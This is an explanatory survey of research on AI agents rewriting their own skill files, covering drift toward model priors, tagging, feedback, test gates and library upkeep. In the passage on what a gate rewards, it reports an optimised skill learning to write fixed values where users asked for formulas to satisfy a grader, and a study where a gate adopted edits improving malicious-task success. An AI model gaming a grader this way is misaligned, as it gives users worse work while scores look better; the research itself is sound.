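The largest losses came from rewriting a different kind of document, the written airline or shop policies that customer-service agents must follow in the benchmark τ²-bench. After thirty rewrites, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6% and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. A company's rules on refunds or rebooking are partly arbitrary, so once a rewrite drops the exact rule, a model is unlikely to work it out again.

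### What the rewrites removed

To see what had changed, Guo and colleagues needed to know what each model would have written unaided, which they call the model's prior for a skill. They sampled it by asking the model to write ten skills from the one-sentence topic, at a similar length, without showing it the expert's document.

They then split each original skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs or code blocks. The SkillsBench skills contained 6,605 items. A judge model compared each item with the ten self-written skills and counted how many conveyed the same content. Shared words or file names alone did not count as a match. An item whose content appeared in none of the ten was outside the prior.

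Most of the ten samples would probably include the advice in `run-tests` to run the whole suite after a change, but none would include the path `tests/web`, because nobody could guess it from the topic "running a project's tests".

The judge also checked whether each item survived the rewriting with its full meaning. After thirty rounds, 23.1% of the items outside the prior survived, averaged over models and benchmarks. The survival rate was 84.2% for items that appeared in all ten samples, which are the ones the model writes most reliably, and about 65% for items that appeared in at least one sample.

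Part of the gap arose in the first rewrite, which on SkillsBench removed or weakened about half of the items outside the prior, compared with 23% of the rest. Lost items inside the prior also came back more often. Of those lost in the first round, 30% were present again after thirty rounds, compared with 6% of the lost items outside the prior. A model may well write familiar advice again after deleting it, but when it deletes an unfamiliar path or exception, it loses the only copy.

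These counts depend on a model's judgment, so Guo and colleagues tested the judge. When they gave it the original document as the rewrite, it marked nothing as lost. When they gave it a skill written for another task, it marked only 1.3% of the items as kept. Other judge models classified some items differently but found the same large gap. Thirty more samples from GPT-5.6-Luna also supported the division, since an item missing from the first ten skills appeared in only 1.1% of the new ones on average.

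The researchers tested whether losing unusual content did harm or only removed clutter. They put lost items back into the final versions of the skills, after removing any altered copies that would conflict with them. In one version of each skill they restored only the lost items outside the prior, in another only those within it, and in a third all of them.

| Skill version | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
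|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Lost items inside the prior restored | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Lost items outside the prior restored | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| All lost items restored | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the lost items outside the prior recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, twice as much as restoring the other lost items. Restoring both groups gained little more. This is good evidence that losing the expert's unusual content caused much of the decline. Even with every lost item restored, the skills remained 4 to 6 points below the originals, perhaps because of text the rewriter had added or a less useful order.

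The restored versions did not all regain the same amount of text, so the researchers also ran the test in reverse with two models. They deleted up to about a quarter of each original SkillsBench skill, removing the same number of words whether the deleted content was outside the prior or not. Deleting items outside the prior lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points on average, while deleting other content raised it by 0.6 points. The gap between the two kinds of deletion was 8.0 points for GPT-5.6-Luna and 2.3 for GPT-6.1-Sol, and each model ran each version only once.

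### Why the text drifts

If a skill says that the tests for `packages/web` are in `tests/web`, an agent that rewrites the skill without new information cannot check whether this is true. It can either copy the line or change it to fit its own idea of a good skill. These changes all tend in the same direction, and they accumulate because each rewrite starts from the previous version.

Research on language has a mathematical model of such chains, called iterated learning. One person learns a language from examples, produces new examples, and the next person learns from those. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed the case in which every learner follows Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior *p*(*h*), which gives the probability of each hypothesis *h* about the language before seeing any examples. After seeing data *d*,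 the learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to

*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*)

and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

Suppose that at some point in the chain the learners' hypotheses are distributed according to the prior, *p*(*h*). The data they produce then follow *p*(*d*) = Σₕ *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*). The next learner's hypothesis has the distribution Σ_d *p*(*h* | *d*) *p*(*d*), which is *p*(*h*) again. If the chain can move between any two hypotheses and does not run in a fixed cycle, it approaches the prior from any starting point, and the first teacher's language eventually has no influence.

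The case with two alternatives applies to a single line of a skill, which is either present or absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rewrite drops the line about `tests/web` with probability 0.2 if it is present and adds it with probability 0.01 if it is absent. In the long run, 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or about 5%, of versions contain the line. Each rewrite multiplies the gap between the current probability and this long-run value by 1 − 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.79. A skill that starts with the line has an 80% chance of containing it after one rewrite, 34% after five, 14% after ten and 5% after thirty. For a familiar piece of advice, which the model drops with probability 0.05 and adds back with probability 0.5, the long-run figure is 91%.

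People behave much as the theory predicts. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had each participant learn a relation between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. According to the summary in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the answers settled on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever the starting relation. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the same method to sample language models' priors, but cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

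The theorem does not describe skill rewriting exactly, because a rewriter sees the complete previous version and could copy it word for word, with no drift. The skills in Guo and colleagues' experiment also did not converge fully to the prior. The researchers measured how far each skill's wording was from the ten self-written skills, where 1 is the typical distance between two of those ten. The average fell from 1.37 to 1.19 in five rounds and then hardly changed. The rate of loss was not constant either. The first rewrite on SkillsBench removed half of the items outside the prior. At that rate, almost none would be left after ten rounds, but 19% survived all thirty, so some unusual lines evidently last much longer than others.

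The theory does explain the direction of the change and why starting with a better skill gives only temporary protection. It also suggests that outside pressure could stop the drift. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reviews experiments in which chains of learners under no pressure to communicate produced degenerate languages, while chains that had to communicate kept their languages expressive. For a skill, comparable pressure would have to come from outside the text, such as a task that fails when the line about `tests/web` is missing. Even web access made some difference. When Guo and colleagues turned off web search for one model on MedCalc-Bench, the drop in its score after thirty rewrites grew from 4.3 to 7.0 points.

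### Marking the expert's content

If an expert's skill is valuable because of its unusual items, an agent might benefit from paying more attention to them. Guo and colleagues based a method called SkillDiff on this idea, and it leaves every word of the skill in place.

1. The model writes ten skills from the topic alone.
2. A judge compares them with the original and finds the items that appear in none of the ten.
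3. A program puts a bold tag, the word FOCUS, on each of those items.
4. A note under the title asks the agent to carry the tagged steps, parameters and exceptions into its plan as written, without simplifying them.

In `run-tests`, the tags would probably go on the script that starts the database and on the exception for `packages/web`. SkillDiff adds an average of 129 words to each SkillsBench skill. It makes 21 model calls per skill, once, before any agent runs. Removing the tags and the note restores the original file exactly.

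The tagged skills raised the SkillsBench pass rate by an average of 4.8 points over the untagged originals, and all six agents gained. The researchers ran both versions in the same batch to rule out drift over time. The average depends heavily on GPT-5.6-Luna, which gained 12.6 points. The other five gained 3.2 on average, ranging from 1.1 points, which is a single task, to 5.7. If tagging had no effect and each agent were equally likely to gain or lose, all six would gain about 1.6% of the time, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The comparison also does not show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right items and how much from a note that tells the agent to follow the skill closely.

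SkillDiff tags content that a model would not have written, whether or not it is correct. It would tag an expert's typo in a path or a command that stopped working last month, and the agent would be told to follow both exactly. This matters little on SkillsBench, where reviewers had checked the skills for errors. In a library that agents edit themselves, SkillDiff would tag the mistaken rule `tests/<name>` from the login-page example as readily as the correct exception.

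### How far this applies to session reviews

In the rewriting experiment, Guo and colleagues had the model rewrite the whole skill document without any evidence of how the skill had performed. The reviewer in the login-page session had a transcript that included the user's correction, and it changed one step. Both differences should make an end-of-session review safer, so the 14.6-point loss is not an estimate of what thirty session reviews would do to a skill.

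A transcript can contain information that was in neither the skill nor the model. For example, no model could know from training where the web tests are, and the correct edit added their location to the library. An agent that rewrites skills without feedback has no such source of new information, except what it finds on the web.

But a session provides evidence only about the parts of a skill that the agent used. The login-page transcript showed that step 2 was wrong for one package, and gave no reason to reword the other steps. If the reviewer tidies those steps as well, it is rewriting them without feedback.

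The same problem later affects the good edit. Suppose the next review follows a session on `packages/api`. The reviewer sees two lines about `packages/web`, but its transcript neither mentions them nor includes the conversation that justified them. A reviewer asked to keep skills short and general, as Hermes Agent's is, could reasonably take them for leftovers from a single incident and remove them. Lessons from earlier sessions can therefore be lost in the same way as an expert's knowledge.

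Patching reduces this risk because lines outside the patch stay unchanged, but it doesn't remove it. If each review touched a random 5% of a skill's lines and ruined half of the unusual lines it touched, the skill would lose 2.5% of its remaining unusual lines per review, and 47% would survive thirty reviews (0.975³⁰). These numbers are invented, and a careful reviewer would do better, but they illustrate how damage from small edits can add up when reviews are frequent. A single request to shorten, merge or reorganise a skill is much closer to the experiment, in which the first rewrite alone lowered scores by an average of 7.1 points.

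The closest test of repeated reviews is small, covering one model and one category of tasks. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write skills for office-software tasks and revise them over four rounds. The model could draw on its own attempts at the tasks but had no outside judgment of them. Accuracy rose briefly after the first revision and then fell sharply, while the skills covered no more of what the tasks required than before. When a teacher supplied feedback, the skills improved. The model had written the original skills itself, so the loss of expert content cannot explain the fall. Zhong and colleagues attribute it to revisions that rearranged the text without filling its gaps and led the agent away from steps that had worked. Access to a transcript therefore does not guarantee that a revision will help, at least when the model alone judges what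 the transcript means.

Assigning the review to a different model, as Hermes Agent now does, offers limited protection. The six models in Guo and colleagues' study had much the same blind spots. Of the SkillsBench items outside one model's prior, 82% were also outside another's, compared with 48% if the two sets had been unrelated. When GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol used each other's rewritten skills, both still did worse than with the originals. A person who knows the project is a better safeguard because they know details such as where the web tests are.

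These results don't show that Hermes Agent's untested edits make its skills worse on average, because no experiment here ran a patching reviewer on real transcripts for thirty sessions and compared its library with a frozen copy. They do give a reason to limit what a review may change. Guo and colleagues recommend directing edits to the problems that feedback identifies and protecting content outside the prior. They also point to ACE, a method that makes incremental updates because rewriting can lose detail even when feedback guides it. A loop could use the ten self-written skills to find the lines that need protection and lock them before each review, but Guo and colleagues leave that for future work.

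## What feedback and testing add

A model that rewrites a skill without feedback has only the old text and its prior knowledge. Feedback can add a fact that is in neither. Testing compares the results of using the old and new text, so it can catch a bad edit even when the feedback behind it was sound. For example, the user's correction in the login-page session was accurate, but it could still have led to the mistaken rule `tests/<name>`.

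### What a reviewer learns from each kind of feedback

In the login-page session, `run-tests` sent the agent to a folder with no tests. The table lists the ways a reviewer could have learned of the problem, starting with the one that adds the most to what the reviewing model already knew.

| Feedback | What the reviewer learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| User's correction | The web tests are in `tests/web` | Whether other packages follow the same pattern |
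| Error message | No test files match `packages/web` | Where the tests are |
| Test or verifier | The login fix passes or fails | Why, and whether the skill played a part |
| Runs with and without the skill | The agent uses the wrong command only when it loads `run-tests` | The right command, unless one of the runs finds it |
| Another model's judgement | Step 2 looks too rigid | Whether that opinion is right |

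A user's correction can contain a fact that no model could predict, sometimes with the reason for it. An error message also comes from the project, but it usually describes a symptom rather than the cause. A pass or fail result gives one bit of information, although some verifiers also list the failed checks. Comparing runs with and without the skill helps a reviewer decide whether the skill contributed to a failure.

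Another model's judgement comes last. A model that has read only the same transcript and skill adds no new facts, and in the rewriting experiments, different models had much the same blind spots. A model that has also run the tests or read the project's documentation may know more, but the new information comes from those sources.

This order is based on reasoning, since none of the studies below compares all five kinds on the same skills. It applies only to writing an edit. For deciding whether to keep an edit, a test is more useful than a comment because a system can run it hundreds of times on the old and new versions of the skill.

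### Revisions that add missing facts

*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of revisions to real skills. The researchers reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills from 856 public code repositories and compared the first and last version of each. Of the 2,608 skills whose text differed, 55% had gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure. About 38% of the revision commits carried the signature of an AI agent or bot.

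The researchers turned added rules into test requests, which they call probes:

1. A program picks out a line that a maintainer added and that tells the agent to use a specific command, path or identifier.
2. A model writes a realistic user request that needs the rule but does not mention it.
3. The model under test answers the request with the old version of the skill and again with the new one.
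4. A program checks whether each answer contains the required command or path.

For example, a skill for organising notes gained an instruction to read `knowledge/projects/_index.md`. When asked to file a note about marketing strategy in the right project folder, the agent mentioned the index in none of 80 answers with the old skill and in 43 with the new one.

Across 300 probes and 16 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), average compliance rose from about 25% to 66%. The gain came mainly from rules with a command or path that the old skill lacked, where compliance rose by 51 to 66 percentage points, depending on the model. When the old text already contained the command or path, the gain was only 8 points, though compliance started at 61%, which left less room to improve. Adding unrelated text of the same length as the revision had no detectable effect, and revisions that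 changed only prose or examples raised compliance with a skill's existing rules by less than 2 points. The results fit the rewriting experiments, in which most of the value of an expert's skill came from content the model would not have written itself.

An agent can give the right path in its answer without using it, so Wang and colleagues also gave four agents 80 tasks in a sandbox. Adding the new skill text to the prompt raised the rate at which agents took the required action by an average of 23 percentage points. Human judges, who did not know which version an agent had used, assessed the finished work of three of the agents. The share they judged correct rose by 10 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rise was 6 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

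These agents were given the skill's full text from the start. When they saw only its name and description and had to decide whether to open it, the gain in required actions fell from 23 points to 12. Sonnet 4.5 kept its whole gain, while the three open models kept about 38% of theirs. The sandbox may have exaggerated the loss, because it displayed only the beginning and end of a long file. In the two agents the researchers examined, the new rule was in the hidden part about 30% of the times an agent opened the skill.

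All these figures apply only to requests that need the new rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that 25% of later commits in the relevant part of a project need it. If the rule makes no difference to the rest, the average gain in required actions across all these commits is about 6 points.

A revision added 18–19% to the input tokens of a single answer, but it had no detectable effect on the cost of a whole sandbox task because the agents took fewer steps. Loading a skill at all had a larger effect, adding 37–57% to the tokens an agent used on a task. For one in five combinations of rule and model, the revision added tokens with no detectable gain in compliance.

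The models are old or small by the standards of December 2026. The open-weight ones date from December 2023 to February 2026 and have at most 32 billion parameters, and Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025. All of them ran with reasoning off or at the lowest setting. A stronger agent may find a missing path by searching the project, but a file listing doesn't show that the project requires using that path. Newer models in the study also gained about as much as older ones from the same families. One agent, Qwen 3.5-27B, took the required action 19 points more often with the new skill even on tasks where it had come across the missing name by itself with the old one.

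### Comments from the people who use the agent

Segner (2026), in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, describes a loop that collects missing facts from people. Warp makes a terminal and tools for coding agents. Its engineers complained that their code-review agent made unhelpful comments, and rewriting its prompt by hand after each failure took too much work. Warp now uses two skills for each agent. One contains the instructions for the job, such as reviewing code, and the other tells a second agent, the improver, how to revise the first skill.

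The improver runs on a schedule. In Warp's example, an agent that sorts new GitHub issues failed to apply the label "ready to spec", which invites contributors to start writing a specification, to one of them. A maintainer commented on the issue to say which label he expected and why. The improver later ran a script to collect recent issues with such comments, compared the agent's suggestions with the human responses, and proposed the smallest edit that captured the lesson. The edit told the agent to apply the label when an issue describes a real problem, even if the design of the solution is still open. The improver submitted the edit as a pull request with an explanation, and the agent would use the new text only after a person approved and merged it.

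In this arrangement, people supply the fact at the start and check the wording at the end. Warp also advises teams to assume that some feedback will be wrong and to limit whose comments count. But the account is a company case study on the website of Anthropic, whose models Warp uses. It includes no controlled comparison and no before-and-after figures for the agents' quality. Warp's reviewers may also have improved for other reasons, such as better models.

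Warp recommends writing principles rather than rules, with the reasons behind them, so that an agent can handle cases the author did not foresee. Wang and colleagues' finding that the gains came from specific commands and paths does not rule this out, because their method could test only rules that a program can check and would have missed the benefit of a good principle. A principle such as "Look for repeated code" may well help a reviewer, but an agent could not work out a specific path such as `tests/web` from a principle.

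Teacher feedback can improve a skill's content without improving the agent's accuracy. In *SkillLearnBench*, an expert with access to the human-written skills answered the agent's questions after each failed attempt without revealing the solution. In the small four-round test described earlier, accuracy kept rising with this help, unlike with self-revision. But across all 20 tasks and six models, with fewer rounds, accuracy averaged 27.5% with teacher feedback, 31.1% with self-revision, and 30.4% with skills written in a single pass, compared with 74.5% with human-written skills. The taught skills covered more of what the tasks required than the self-revised ones, but the agent invoked 60% of them, compared with 67% of the self-revised skills.

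### Comparing runs to find the fault

Many loops have no user to explain a failure, so the cause has to be inferred from the agent's actions. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, borrow a method programmers use to find bugs. They run each task several times and look for actions that occur more often in failed runs than in successful ones. Then they check which skill files the agent had read before taking those actions.

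In one example, an agent built a server for searching documents. It imported a document through one database connection and searched through another. Because the database existed only in memory, the second connection had no access to the first one's data, and the check failed with the error "no such table: documents". The message identified the missing table but not the cause. The reference file the agent had read contained no rule about sharing a connection, so the system added one, along with a rule about shutting down that a second task had shown was needed. On a third task, which the system had not used for writing the edit, the agent produced both faults when using the original skill and neither when using the revised one.

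This method compares runs that all have access to the skill, so it can fail to identify behaviour that would have occurred without it. *SelfEvoSkill* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs each task once with the skill and once without it, from the same starting files. If the agent makes the same mistake in both runs, there is little reason to blame the skill. If the mistake appears only when the skill is loaded, a model searches the skill for the passage that caused it. In one case, a skill for removing names from papers stopped the job unless more than 80% of the text remained, though the task required only 60%. The system corrected the limit, and the task's score rose from 0 to 1.

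A single pair of runs can still mislead, because two runs can differ by chance. But including a run without the skill helped in a test with the model GLM-5.2. When the researchers replaced that run with a second one that used the skill, the average score fell from 64.0% to 59.4%, a difference of about four of the 89 tasks.

The main result was much larger. With Claude Opus 4.8, revised skills scored 73.9%, compared with 56.7% for the benchmark's curated skills and 40.9% with no skill. However, the system revised each skill over as many as five rounds on the same task used to score it, so the skill could preserve what the agent had worked out in earlier attempts. Each figure is also the better of two results. The experiment shows that an agent can adapt a skill to a particular task, but not that the revised skill would help with other tasks.

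Gao and colleagues describe the method as working without external outcome supervision because the reviewer never receives the benchmark's score. But it still receives feedback in the sense used here, since a fixed program checks each run against the task's explicit requirements, such as file names and column labels. In 14 of 25 failures they examined, the revised skill contained the right guidance but the agent did not follow it. Another five came from bad revisions. Better diagnosis could have prevented some of these, but further edits to the skill's text would not necessarily have helped with the 14.

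### Testing each edit before keeping it

SkillOpt, a system from Microsoft and several Chinese universities, accepts an edit only if it improves the agent's score on tasks that played no part in writing it. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, divide a benchmark's tasks into training, selection and test sets. With the default settings, one step works as follows:

1. An agent attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill, and the benchmark scores the results.
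2. A second model, the optimizer, reads the failures and successes in groups of eight and proposes lines to add, delete or replace.
3. The optimizer merges and ranks the proposals and keeps no more than four edits. This limit falls to two as training goes on.
4. The agent attempts the selection tasks with the edited skill. The new version replaces the old one only if its score is strictly higher.
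5. If the new version fails, the optimizer keeps a record of the rejected edits and the drop in score, so that it can avoid repeating them.

The researchers used the test set only to report results. They ran SkillOpt on six benchmarks covering search questions, spreadsheets, office files, document images, mathematics and simulated household tasks. Without a coding harness, GPT-5.5 averaged 58.8% with no skill and 82.3% with the optimised skill. Human-written skills averaged 73.7%, so most of that gain was available without SkillOpt. Compared with no skill, the optimised skills raised scores by 24.8 points in Codex and 19.1 points in Claude Code.

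The final skills behind these results each contained only one to four accepted updates and were under 2,000 tokens long. Training each skill took 21 million to 214 million tokens, mostly because the agent had to attempt so many tasks. This training happens only once, but it uses far more tokens than reviewing a single session would.

The headline scores may be somewhat too high. Yang and colleagues compared different settings on three benchmarks, where their headline results for GPT-5.5 are 87.3%, 80.7% and 66.9%. Each matches the best result from varying the batch sizes, edit limit or schedule. The default settings produced 87.1%, 77.5% and 61.3%. If the researchers chose the settings by their test scores, they partly fitted the method to the test set. Even the default scores are well above those of the human-written skills, though, so the choice of settings does not account for all of the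 improvement.

Microsoft has adapted the method for everyday use. SkillOpt-Sleep, which ecosyste.ms lists as a preview from June 15, 2026, reviews a user's past sessions on demand or every night. It reruns recurring tasks and proposes changes to the user's skills and instruction files. According to skills.sh's *SkillOpt-Sleep*, the default gate keeps only changes that improve a held-out score, and the live files don't change until the user adopts the changes or turns on automatic adoption.

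### Why small patches keep more detail

ACE, the incremental update method that Guo and colleagues point to, was a response to context collapse, in which a model that repeatedly rewrote a long document of lessons could suddenly reduce it to a short summary. When this happened, the agent's accuracy also fell. ACE keeps lessons as separate entries and changes them one at a time, so the model can add a new lesson without rewriting all the old ones.

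A gate gives limited protection against this loss because it can only detect damage to lines that its tasks use. Suppose one task in 50 needs the line about `tests/web`, and a rewrite drops that line. If the gate has 50 randomly chosen tasks, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them needs it. The rewrite's clearer layout might then raise the score, and the gate would accept the rewrite without the line. A patch to a different step would have left the line in place.

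Small changes are also easier to evaluate. If a gate accepts or rejects twenty changes together, nobody learns which ones helped. *EVISKILL* (2026) describes a system that replays edits in the situations that prompted them. If the combined revision fails the overall test, the system can still keep the edits that replay supports and reconsider them later, without adding them to the validated skill.

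The experimental evidence for limiting the number of edits is weaker than the argument for it. When Yang and colleagues removed the limit, scores fell by 2.5, 1.8 and 4.0 points on the three benchmarks. But these drops could be noise, since two runs listed with the same limit of four edits differed by 4.8 points on the mathematics benchmark. A limit of sixteen also did about as well as a limit of four.

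SkillOpt also reserves a section of each skill for lessons that hold up over a longer period, and ordinary edits cannot overwrite it. Removing this section and the optimizer's own long-term notes lowered the spreadsheet score from 77.5% to 55.0%, the largest drop in any of these tests. Scores on the other two benchmarks fell by less than 2 points. The test removed the long-term lessons along with their protection, so it does not show how much the protection alone helped.

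### Skills that a program can check

The instruction "run the tests for the package you changed" is hard to test as written. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches a "contract" to each skill. The contract specifies when the skill applies and which observable behavior to check when an agent follows it, such as required steps and forbidden actions. A contract for `run-tests` might require the agent to start the database before its first test command and to leave the test files unchanged.

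After each run, a program compares the agent's actions with the contracts that apply. A run that meets them but fails the task suggests that a contract is too loose or incomplete, while a run that violates them but succeeds suggests that one is too strict. A model then proposes a revision, which the system tests on stored runs before accepting it. The new contract must predict success and failure at least as well as the old one on each of three measures, including how often it wrongly classifies a successful run as a failure.

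The system completed 95.3% of simulated household tasks with this gate and 75.0% without it. It made 10 revisions with the gate and 46 without it, and 9 of the 46 made at least one measure worse. This is one of the few direct tests of removing a gate, but the system trains the model's weights while it edits the library, so bad revisions may also have spoiled the training. When Ma and colleagues held the trained model fixed and changed only the library, success was 78.6% with no skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one, so the changes to the library added 6.3 points. The effect for coding agents that edit skills without retraining the model should be closer to this.

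### What a gate rewards

A gate selects for whatever its test measures. In one SkillOpt run on spreadsheets, the skill gained a rule to write computed values into the cells, even when the user's request mentioned formulas, because the benchmark's grader reads the values. That raises the score, but a user who wanted the totals to update would get a worse spreadsheet. A spreadsheet skill trained in Codex also raised the score in Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%, so its rules were not specific to one harness, but they may have been specific to the grader, which was the same in both.

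The same problem can make an agent dangerous. *Practice Makes Unsafe* ran SkillOpt-Sleep's routine on a mix of harmless and malicious tasks and counted completing the malicious ones as success, so the gate could adopt an edit because it made the agent better at doing harm. *Branch2Skill* (2026) uses a gate that checks several measures and rejects an edit if any of them gets worse. Such a gate could include a safety measure, but it would still miss harms that nobody measured.

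When no program can score the work, a loop may use another model as the judge, as SkillClaw does in its nightly trials. A judge can also detect things that a pass or fail result doesn't show. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillCoach* that an agent can pass a task by trial and error after choosing the wrong skill and skipping required steps. They had a model score transcripts with a detailed rubric for each task and revised the rubrics after seeing real runs. Measured against human labels, the revised rubrics covered 83.7% of key points, up from 71.6%, and their score for consistently selecting good runs rose from 82% to 96%.

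These results suggest that a model can be a useful judge when it has a detailed, task-specific rubric and must cite evidence. They do not measure how often a judge would approve a harmful edit to a skill, which is the error rate that matters when the judge decides which edits to accept. Programs can disagree with people too. Wang and colleagues wrote programs to check final correctness on 36 of their tasks, and the programs agreed only moderately with the human judges, who agreed closely with one another.

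Even a fairly accurate judge can let in many useless edits if most proposals are useless. Suppose one proposed edit in five helps, and the judge approves 80% of the helpful edits and 30% of the others. Out of 100 proposals, it approves 16 that help and 24 that don't, so only 40% of the accepted edits are improvements.

### How many runs a gate needs

An agent's results vary from run to run, so a small improvement is hard to tell from luck. Suppose the old skill has a 50% pass rate and the new one a 55% pass rate. The standard approximation for the number of independent runs that each version needs is

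*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

- *p* is the pass rate, here 0.5.
- *d* is the gain to detect, here 0.05.
- *z*₁ = 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that two equally good versions appear to differ in only 5% of tests.
- *z*₂ = 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the test detects a real gain of this size four times out of five.

The result is about 1,570 runs per version, or 3,140 in total. Because *d* is squared, larger gains need far fewer runs. A gain of 20 points needs about 100 runs per version.

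Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed. Many tasks are so easy or so hard that both versions get the same result, so they don't help show which is better. If the new version alone succeeds on 10% of tasks and the old version alone on 5%, the gain is still 5 points, but about 470 paired tasks are enough, or 940 runs instead of 3,140. The reduction depends on how often the results agree. If a task's difficulty had no influence on the outcome, pairing would save almost no runs.

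Published studies also have these limits. Wang and colleagues had 72 usable pairs for Sonnet 4.5, which gave them only about a 50% chance of detecting a 13-point gain. They calculate that an 80% chance would have required about 125 pairs.

Many skill gates compare the scores of the old and new versions without testing whether the difference is statistically significant. Suppose an edit has no effect, and each version has an independent 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks. The new version will still score strictly higher, and so pass the gate, 44% of the time. If the gate also accepts ties, the edit will pass 56% of the time.

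Repeated selection makes the problem worse. Suppose a loop tries 20 useless edits on 100 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. If the true pass rate is 50% for every version and the results are independent, the winner will score about 59% on average. The extra 9 points are luck and will disappear on new tasks. Requiring a significant gain on a two-sided test at the 5% level helps, but a useless edit will still pass 2.5% of the time, and with 20 such edits there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If the loop also reuses the same tasks every night, it gradually selects text that suits those tasks. A separate test set that the loop never uses to choose edits can show how much of the apparent gain is real.

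A single user rarely has hundreds of repeatable tasks. With 20 runs of each version, a gate can reliably detect only gains of roughly 40 percentage points. Some edits do produce gains that large. For example, one project in Wang and colleagues' study added a rule to run `allium check`, and compliance rose from 7% to 99%. A few runs are enough to confirm a fix for a missing command or path, but not to show whether a change in wording made the skill slightly better.

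## Keeping a growing skill library correct and under human control

A gate compares two versions of one skill, but an agent works with the whole library. Every new skill lengthens the list of descriptions, and every stored command can go out of date, so a library can get worse even when each edit was sensible on its own. Agents also make many of these edits when nobody is watching, so people need ways to find and reverse the bad ones.

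### How sensible edits add up to a worse library

After a few months of session reviews, the web project could have three skills for one job. In one session, `run-tests` fails to load because the user never mentions tests, so the reviewing agent creates `check-web-change`. Another review produces `verify-before-commit`. Both new skills contain the command for the web tests, and both help in later sessions. Then the team moves the web tests to a new folder, a user corrects the agent, and the reviewing agent updates only `run-tests`. The other two skills now contain a command that no longer works, and the wording of the next request determines which of the three the agent loads.

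Jiang and colleagues call this kind of accumulation "skill debt", by analogy with technical debt in hastily written software. The edit histories in *SKILL-KD* (2026) contain examples. A rule for extracting numbers from documents was changed to keep units such as "mg", then to drop units that the question already mentioned, and then again for currencies, each time to fit the latest example. A spreadsheet skill grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including fixes for particular cells in particular files. Those fixes came from real failures, but few later tasks would involve the same cells.

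Repeated edits to a skill may not fix the original problem. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), an agent learned to use the image editor GIMP over 35 rounds. The system repeatedly accepted edits to its skill for adding a transparency channel, but the agent completed that task in only 2 of the 35 rounds.

### Crowded descriptions and wrong choices

A large skill library takes up context even in sessions that use none of its skills, because every session starts with a list of their names and descriptions. At the specification's estimate of 100 tokens per skill, the list for a library of 400 skills takes up 40,000 tokens, a fifth of a 200,000-token context window. The harness sends the list again with each call to the model, so a session with 50 calls involves processing 2 million tokens of names and descriptions, though providers usually charge less for repeated text.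 If every description used its full 1,024 characters, the list would take up more than 100,000 tokens, at about four characters per token.

A harness can limit the list, but then it hides skills. Under Claude Code's default limit, only about twenty of the 400 skills would keep a 100-token description. The model would have to recognise the rest by name.

A larger library can also make an agent worse at choosing the right skill. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills with models from the GPT-4o family. Accuracy in choosing a skill held steady up to a certain library size and then dropped sharply. Similarity between skills played a large part in the drop. Having the model choose a category first and then a skill within it helped.

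Newer experiments have found different problems as skill libraries grow. In *Skill-Use* (2026), performance fell when the library grew from one skill to ten, then changed little up to thirty. In most failed runs, the model loaded no skill. *Skill++* (2026) classified 200 selection errors in a growing library. A similar new skill replaced the right one in 46.0% of them, and generic or redundant skills filled the available slots in 41.5%. The kind of library may explain the difference. The extra skills in *Skill-Use* were a random sample, so few would have resembled the right one. An agent-written library is likely to have more near-duplicates, because the agent keeps writing skills for the same kinds of work.

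Some evidence suggests that removing skills helps. In *Selm* (2026), adding five skills to a spreadsheet library left accuracy at 17.5%. In the next round, the system added two skills and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Both changes were made together in a single run, so it is unclear which one mattered. *SkillOps* (2026) tested libraries of up to 2,000 skills while raising the degree of deliberate damage from 15% to 90%. At the largest size, its system completed 80.5% of tasks, more than 31 points ahead of the next best. The system removes damaged skills but also plans tasks differently from its rivals, so its lead does not measure the effect of maintenance alone.

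### How developers maintain skills on GitHub

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest study of skill upkeep. It covers 84,200 skills and 750,898 commits (saved sets of changes) from 7,776 public GitHub repositories, with data up to April. After their first commit, 58.5% of the skills changed fewer than five times, while 4% changed more than twenty times. Most of the frequently changed skills were packages with scripts, extra documents or other project resources. Changes came in bursts, with 83.1% made within a week of the previous change.

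The average skill probably gets less upkeep than these figures suggest, because the sample included only skills with more than three commits. More than a third of the skills the researchers first collected had no valid commit after the one that created them.

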